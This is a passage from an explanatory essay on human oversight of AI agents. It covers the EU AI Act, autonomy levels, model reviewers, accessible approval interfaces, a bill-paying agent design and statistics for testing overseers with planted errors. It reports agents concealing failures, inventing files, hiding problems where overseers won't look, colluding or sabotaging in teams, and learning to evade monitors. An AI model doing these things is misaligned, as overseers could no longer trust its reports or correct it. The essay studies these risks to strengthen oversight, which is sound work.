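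If the hospital writes its own software to add the missing line, it may take on new duties, because a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, according to the text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. A tool that only reads the existing data aloud probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification, but one that changes which patients the overseer hears about first might, if it affects whether the system still meets Article 14. This is also an inference, but the risk of becoming the provider could discourage a cautious hospital from fixing the interface itself.

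### Do oversight rules excuse bad systems?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, often accepting bad recommendations and overriding good ones. Yet having an overseer reassures officials, who then adopt systems they might otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer.

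In the hospital, managers might buy a system that underrates chest pain in women, reasoning that a clinician will check its rankings. If a patient then dies, an inquiry might focus on why the clinician didn't override the ranking, and the clinician's name in the log would make this easier.

Article 14 of the AI Act treats oversight as protection against risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, including those on accuracy and data quality. Legally, therefore, an overseer can't make up for a system that fails those requirements. But whether a system is accurate enough is a judgement, and a provider may judge more generously if a person will check the results.

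A second reply is that how well people can oversee AI systems depends on the conditions. Sterz and colleagues set out those conditions, and in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, better prompts helped people block more unsafe requests. This answers the claim that people can't oversee AI systems, but not the claim that oversight gives false reassurance. Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands, and a log would have recorded a person's approval for each one they let through.

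In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that people in these positions can have purposes other than correcting errors, such as treating those affected with dignity or giving them someone to hold responsible. They want lawmakers to specify which purpose a person should serve. A patient may well want a clinician to explain a decision even if the clinician rarely improves it. That is a reason to keep a clinician involved, but it doesn't make the triage system safer.

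Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before they start. The AI Act requires part of this. Before using the triage system, the public hospital would have to assess its effects on fundamental rights and describe its planned human oversight. Green would also require the hospital to show that its overseers catch wrong rankings. That seems reasonable for a system that decides who waits, and the hospital would have to test the interface with the people who will use it, including the blind clinician.

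## Designing and testing oversight tools for more capable agents

More capable agents make fewer mistakes, but they work for longer, in larger teams, and on tasks the overseer couldn't have done alone. Researchers and companies have proposed four main responses: training specialist overseers, adapting the interface so that more people can oversee, leaving single actions to model reviewers, and building in support for overseers' attention and judgement. For stopping individual dangerous commands, the evidence is strongest for model reviewers. But people still have to make the decisions that are hardest to judge, and hardly any studies have been large enough to show which interfaces help with those.

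### What changes as agents improve

Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under its previous default. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much longer run, in which 1,000 agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them. Each agent had an isolated workspace with no internet access. A model reviewer checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline.

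The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Nobody therefore has to read its nearly two million lines, which would take a person more than 1,000 hours at two seconds a line. A person only has to check that the 60 statements the agents set out to prove, and the definitions they use, match what was intended.

Few jobs have a checker like that. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that legal work needs a qualified person to assess it, and that a long-term plan has no known best answer to compare it with. It also warns that a team's planning is spread across many agents' records, so no single log shows how the team reached a decision. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), experiments with groups of Claude agents produced coordination failures, collusion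 and sabotage. Someone who reads only one agent's trace might find nothing wrong. Models are also becoming harder to monitor in general, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Rarer errors are harder to catch, but the work can still be safer because fewer errors get through. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 tasks and its overseer catches 60 per cent of them, leaving 20. A better agent makes five errors in the same number of tasks, and the overseer, who has stopped expecting errors, catches only one, leaving four. If the company responds to the improvement by letting the agent make larger payments, however, those four errors may cost more than the earlier 20 did.

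### Levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, because developers can make even a very capable agent consult its user before every action. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. The last column applies them to an agent that pays suppliers.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Example |
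|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | The manager pays the bills, and the agent looks up order numbers |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over at any time | The manager handles new suppliers and the agent handles the rest |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences, but may be unable to take over | The agent asks which bills to pay first when cash is short |
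| 4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions and resolves problems that block the agent | The agent asks only before large payments |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and has an emergency off-switch | The agent pays everything |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. That is reasonable, but the levels describe what the user is supposed to do, not how carefully they do it. An approver who clicks "allow" every time is in practice an observer. Feng and colleagues recognise this problem, noting that an agent that needs only a simple approval to start earning money on its own is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

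One label per agent is also too coarse. The agent that pays suppliers could work at level 5 when it reads invoices and at level 2 when somebody has to negotiate a late payment. It seems more useful to set a level for each kind of action.

Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's autonomy by the least user involvement it needs to complete a set of tasks. This measures how much help the agent needs, which may be very different from how much supervision it needs. For example, an agent could pay all of a company's bills without help and still be unsafe to leave unsupervised with the company's bank account.

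### Training specialist overseers

Air traffic controllers pass aptitude tests, train in simulators and qualify for a particular area of airspace before they work alone. Overseers of AI agents could be selected and trained in a similar way. Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing people with the expertise to evaluate the work, and teaching them which errors to expect and how to tell fluent output from correct output. They also recommend excluding anyone who benefits when the output is approved, and removing targets that reward volume. For example, a specialist who only checks payments has less reason to hurry than a manager who wants them finished.

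The evidence that skilled programmers resolve more silent defects gives this some support. But controllers all do one well-defined job with standard procedures, while agents work on invoices, legal drafts and software, so there may be no general skill of overseeing agents to select for. An office manager knows that a supplier bills monthly, but a professional overseer in another building would have to ask. Most people who use agents also have no specialist to call on.

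Training also gives overseers only part of what they need. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and identifies four components of effective oversight: knowing what the system can do, seeing what it does, controlling its behaviour, and intervening in time. A course can teach the first, but the others depend largely on the people who build and deploy the agent.

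Limits on workload may be the most useful thing to borrow from air traffic control. When too many aircraft are heading for one area, traffic managers delay some of them, often before take-off. Reid and colleagues propose the same for agents. An organisation would set a maximum review load per person for each level of risk, and track how long requests have been waiting and how long reviewers spend on each. When the load exceeded the limit, the system would slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

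### Making the interface work for more people

One reason to adapt the interface is that ordinary users already oversee agents, whether or not anyone selected them to. At the seminar that Langer and colleagues report on, the computer scientist Motahhare Eslami described users who investigated and publicised algorithmic failures, and often found harms that formal audits had missed, particularly to marginalised groups. If only some people can use the interface, the others' knowledge is lost. The changes often take little work, such as adding a text label to deleted lines for anyone who can't rely on colour.

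However, people who can use an interface may still miss errors. Several of the new displays for traces made people faster and more confident without clearly improving their judgement, and an accessible version could easily do the same. Personalised screens can also leave colleagues discussing a payment without realising that they have seen different facts, for example because one reviewer prefers short text and gets a summary that leaves out dates. It would be safer to let people change the form, order and timing of information while keeping the essential facts the same for everyone.

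Better access is compatible with specialist training. For example, an employer who wants the best specialists has more candidates to choose from if blind accountants can use the oversight interface.

### Leaving single actions to model reviewers

Anthropic's trial suggests that model reviewers check single actions far more reliably than tired people, at least when the action is plainly dangerous. Software with a good record of past events can also stop less obvious violations. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block an agent's actions without human approval, the share of cases in which the agent caused a forbidden effect fell from 43.3 to 5 per cent, with a small loss of legitimate work.

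*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage gate for deciding which actions a person reviews. The software refuses anything on a forbidden list, then allows anything on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they could do. An AI model can review much of the remainder, which leaves people with plans, ambiguous cases and actions whose consequences they would have to answer for.

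Experienced users already divide the work roughly this way. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Garner Health who set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Another, at the software company Gusto, checks each action by hand when an agent works on live systems. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional post, so they may not be typical, but their exceptions are sensible. The reviewer can recognise a destructive command but can't predict how a colleague will take a message.

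The interface should show people a plan before the work starts, and present any exception with its consequences and evidence. Routine actions can be left for a list of changes at the end. Wu and colleagues also advise teams to review an agent's code separately from approving its actions, since an agent can do something harmful while writing a correct program.

Leaving individual users to set the rules alone is a poor choice. Those who did so in Yan's experiment mostly chose "ask", which settled very little in advance. An organisation could set limits that nobody can loosen during a run, and each overseer could add stricter ones. The agent must have no access to the rules.

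The software that applies the rules can also make mistakes. Yan tested a model that sorted tools into categories such as deleting or spending. If a rule had banned a whole category, the model's errors would have let through 14 per cent of the tools in that category and blocked 4 per cent of the tools outside it. The model also labelled some unclear tools differently when it sorted them again.

This division of work faces two serious objections. A reviewer may share the agent's blind spots, especially if both run on similar models, a problem Reid and colleagues call false consensus. People who see only exceptions may also lose touch with the ordinary work that would help them judge those exceptions, as Bainbridge's plant operators did. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people to keep them in practice. For example, the office manager might personally approve every twentieth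 routine payment. This probably wouldn't catch many errors, but it would show the manager what a normal payment looks like.

### When a model writes the summary

If people judge plans and exceptions, they will usually work from summaries, most of them written by models. An agent that summarises its own work can influence how that work is judged. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents can conceal failures by reporting unsupported results, quietly replacing a source they couldn't open, or inventing files. They also warn that an agent able to predict what an overseer won't inspect could hide problems there.

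Using a second model to write the summary removes the most direct conflict of interest, but the second model may accept the agent's account. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by building the summary from a trusted record of the actions and their effects, which never uses the agent's own description. If an agent creates a file from three others, the record treats the new file as containing data from all three, so renaming it can't hide where the data came from. This causes some false alarms, because the agent may have copied nothing sensitive.

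A record like that works for files and payments, but less well for a legal argument or a business plan, where the overseer wants to know whether the reasoning is sound. In those cases, the best available check is probably to compare a random sample of summaries with the full logs. If 2 per cent of summaries are misleading, a person who can recognise a misleading one has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one in a sample of 50, and a 95 per cent chance in a sample of 150.

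Developers can also reduce the agent's incentive to write reassuring summaries. Reid and colleagues recommend not using monitors' scores to train agents, which could reward them for evading the monitors. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires. Nobody seems to have tried this tracking with real overseers, and it would require a reliable measure of tiredness.

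### Supporting attention and judgement

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the other remedies all depend on the overseer still paying attention, so designers should protect that attention. Besides breaks and rotation, they propose that overseers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. At important moments, the screen could display the question "What assumption does this approval rest on?" The office manager might answer that the supplier has changed banks, and then realise that nobody has checked.

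They also suggest looking for signs of fading attention. Reviews may get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or a reviewer may stop asking for more information even when the stakes rise. Both signs are ambiguous, because reviewers also get faster and ask fewer questions as they gain expertise. Planted errors can help tell expertise from carelessness.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better displays would not make such measures unnecessary, because explanations can mislead and no display can fix a long shift or a person's lack of knowledge for the job. They also reject the objection that well-aligned agents will soon need no supervision. They argue that nobody has built such agents yet, and that careless approvals make training on people's ratings unreliable. The first point is stronger, because developers can check ratings against other evidence.

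Time is a bigger practical problem. A question that takes one minute to answer would add only three minutes to a day with three prompts, but it would add 100 minutes to a day with 100, and people would turn it off. Supports of this kind therefore make most sense once a model reviewer has removed the routine requests. Even then, the evidence that such questions improve judgement is weak, as the experiments with cognitive forcing showed.

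### An example: an agent that pays suppliers

Suppose the office manager's company wants an agent to pay its bills. The designers could begin by sorting the agent's actions. The table shows an untested example.

| Action | If it is wrong | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | The manager can correct it | The agent |
| Pay a known supplier a normal amount into the usual account | The company may recover the money | A model reviewer, after which the payment waits until 4 p.m. in a list the manager can cancel from |
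| Pay a new supplier or an unusual amount | The company may lose a large sum | The manager, one payment at a time |
| Change a supplier's bank details | The next payment may go to a thief | The manager, after phoning the supplier on a number already on file |
| Raise its own limits or delete the payment log | The other protections stop working | Nobody, because the software always refuses |

Reversibility can be misleading. A user can change a bank account number back in seconds, but that does not return a payment already sent to the new account. Designers should therefore classify actions by the worst outcome they make possible. They should also limit daily totals as well as single payments, or the agent could pay $9,000 in ten parts of $900 without reaching a $1,000 limit. People are often relaxed about small sums. When Yan's participants approved every action themselves, about a third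 let the assistant buy a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested. Among those who had written their own rules and were asked about the pass, 61 per cent allowed the purchase.

**Choosing what to show.** Hossain and colleagues offer four principles. The prompt repeats the user's original instruction word for word, gives the exact action, states its combined effect, and links each claim to the evidence. For the office manager, it might read:

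> Your instruction: "Pay approved invoices to our usual suppliers."
> Pay Harlow Paper $4,180, to the account ending 2291.
> The agent changed this account today because of an email. The last 11 payments went to the account ending 7305.

The manager could open the email and the payment history from the prompt, which would show if either were missing. Approval would cover only this amount and this account, and any later change would trigger a new prompt. When refusing, the manager should also be able to choose between "not this payment" and "never pay this account", since *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends separating refusal of one action from refusal of a whole approach.

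The alert could appear as text that a screen reader announces, with a sound and a vibration that the manager can turn on or off. The manager could answer by keyboard, touch, voice or a single switch. If nobody answers, the agent should hold the payment. A late fee is usually cheaper than a lost payment. Waiting also gives people who need more time to read or respond the chance to refuse.

**Letting overseers set the pauses.** A manager who finds the work unfamiliar might want to see every payment above $200, and a more experienced one only those above $1,000. The company would set the highest threshold allowed. Specific amounts and payees are probably better settings than broad categories, since 31 of the 35 people who wrote rules for Yan chose "ask" for all spending. As with the browser agent Morae, too many pauses would burden the overseer and too few would hide decisions. The software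 shouldn't raise the threshold by itself after 50 approvals in a row, because *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

**Providing a stop outside the model.** One button, on the computer and the phone, would cancel access to the payment service for the agent and its helpers. The helpers' permissions would also expire every evening, in case the button failed to cancel one. After someone pressed the button, the screen would list which payments had gone out, which were waiting and which the bank might still be able to recall. Anyone in the office could press it, but only the manager or the finance director could restore access.

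### Testing with planted errors

A design like this rests on plausible guesses, so the company should test it with the people who will use it. Testers could plant errors among ordinary requests, such as a duplicate invoice, a changed account number and an amount with two digits swapped. The payment software would hold every planted payment, so no money would be sent if an overseer approved one. Overseers should know that planted errors exist, but not when they will appear.

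Reid and colleagues suggest having people judge some past near misses with plenty of time, then comparing the results with what overseers catch under their normal workload to help locate the problem. Overseers who miss the changed account number even with an hour to look need better information or training, while those who find it easily in an hour but miss it on a busy day need fewer prompts. Reid and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in a finished run and where they could have intervened, to test whether they understood it.

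The most important results are the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and the time it takes to stop the agent. To measure stopping time, the testers could have the agent start paying one invoice repeatedly in a copy of the system, and record the time from the first wrong payment until everything has halted. The results must include people who never stop the agent, because leaving them out would make the interface look better than it is, as may have happened in the driving studies. The share of people who stopped the agent within two minutes is a clearer measure than the average time of those who succeeded.

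The results should appear separately for each group as well as for everyone together. Suppose that 80 sighted overseers and 20 screen-reader users each see one planted error (all these numbers are invented):

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted overseers | 64 of 80 (80%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Screen-reader users | 6 of 20 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Everyone | 70 of 100 (70%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

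The average improves, so a company that looked only at the bottom row would adopt an interface that may be worse for screen-reader users. But that group has only 20 people, so the fall from six catches to four could easily be chance.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose one interface has a true catch rate of 60 per cent and another 40 per cent, and each person sees one planted error. The number of people needed for each interface is:

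n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, which means that if the interfaces were equally good, the test would wrongly report a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so that the test would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. With 0.6 and 0.4, the formula gives:

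n = (1.96 × √0.5 + 0.84 × √0.48)² / 0.2² ≈ 97

The test therefore needs about 97 people per group, or 194 in all. Distinguishing 60 per cent from 50 per cent would take about 388 people per group. Most studies of agent oversight are far smaller. Hossain and colleagues had 20 people for each prompt, the final Magentic-UI experiment had 12 people in total, and ten people compared Morae with other agents.

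Showing each person several errors reduces the number of people needed, but only up to a point, because a careful person tends to catch many of them and a careless person few. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.2 (an assumed figure), ten errors each would reduce the number from 97 people per group to about 28, and a hundred errors each would reduce it only to 21. Planting more errors also makes them more common, which could make people more alert than they would be at work. If errors were kept to one request in 100, a person would have to answer 1,000 requests to see ten. At 33 seconds each, that would take over nine hours, so the test would have to run over days or weeks of normal work.

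Comparisons between groups need even more people. To find out whether a redesign helps screen-reader users 20 percentage points more than it helps others, a study with one error per person would need almost 200 people in each of four groups. Few employers will have that many screen-reader users, so several would have to run the same test and pool their results.

A small test can still find the worst barriers. If half of all screen-reader users can't reach the stop button, a test with five of them has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one who can't. For a barrier that affects one in ten, the chance is 41 per cent. A company could therefore start with a few people from each group, fix whatever prevents them from doing the job, and then pay for the larger study of how many errors each group catches.
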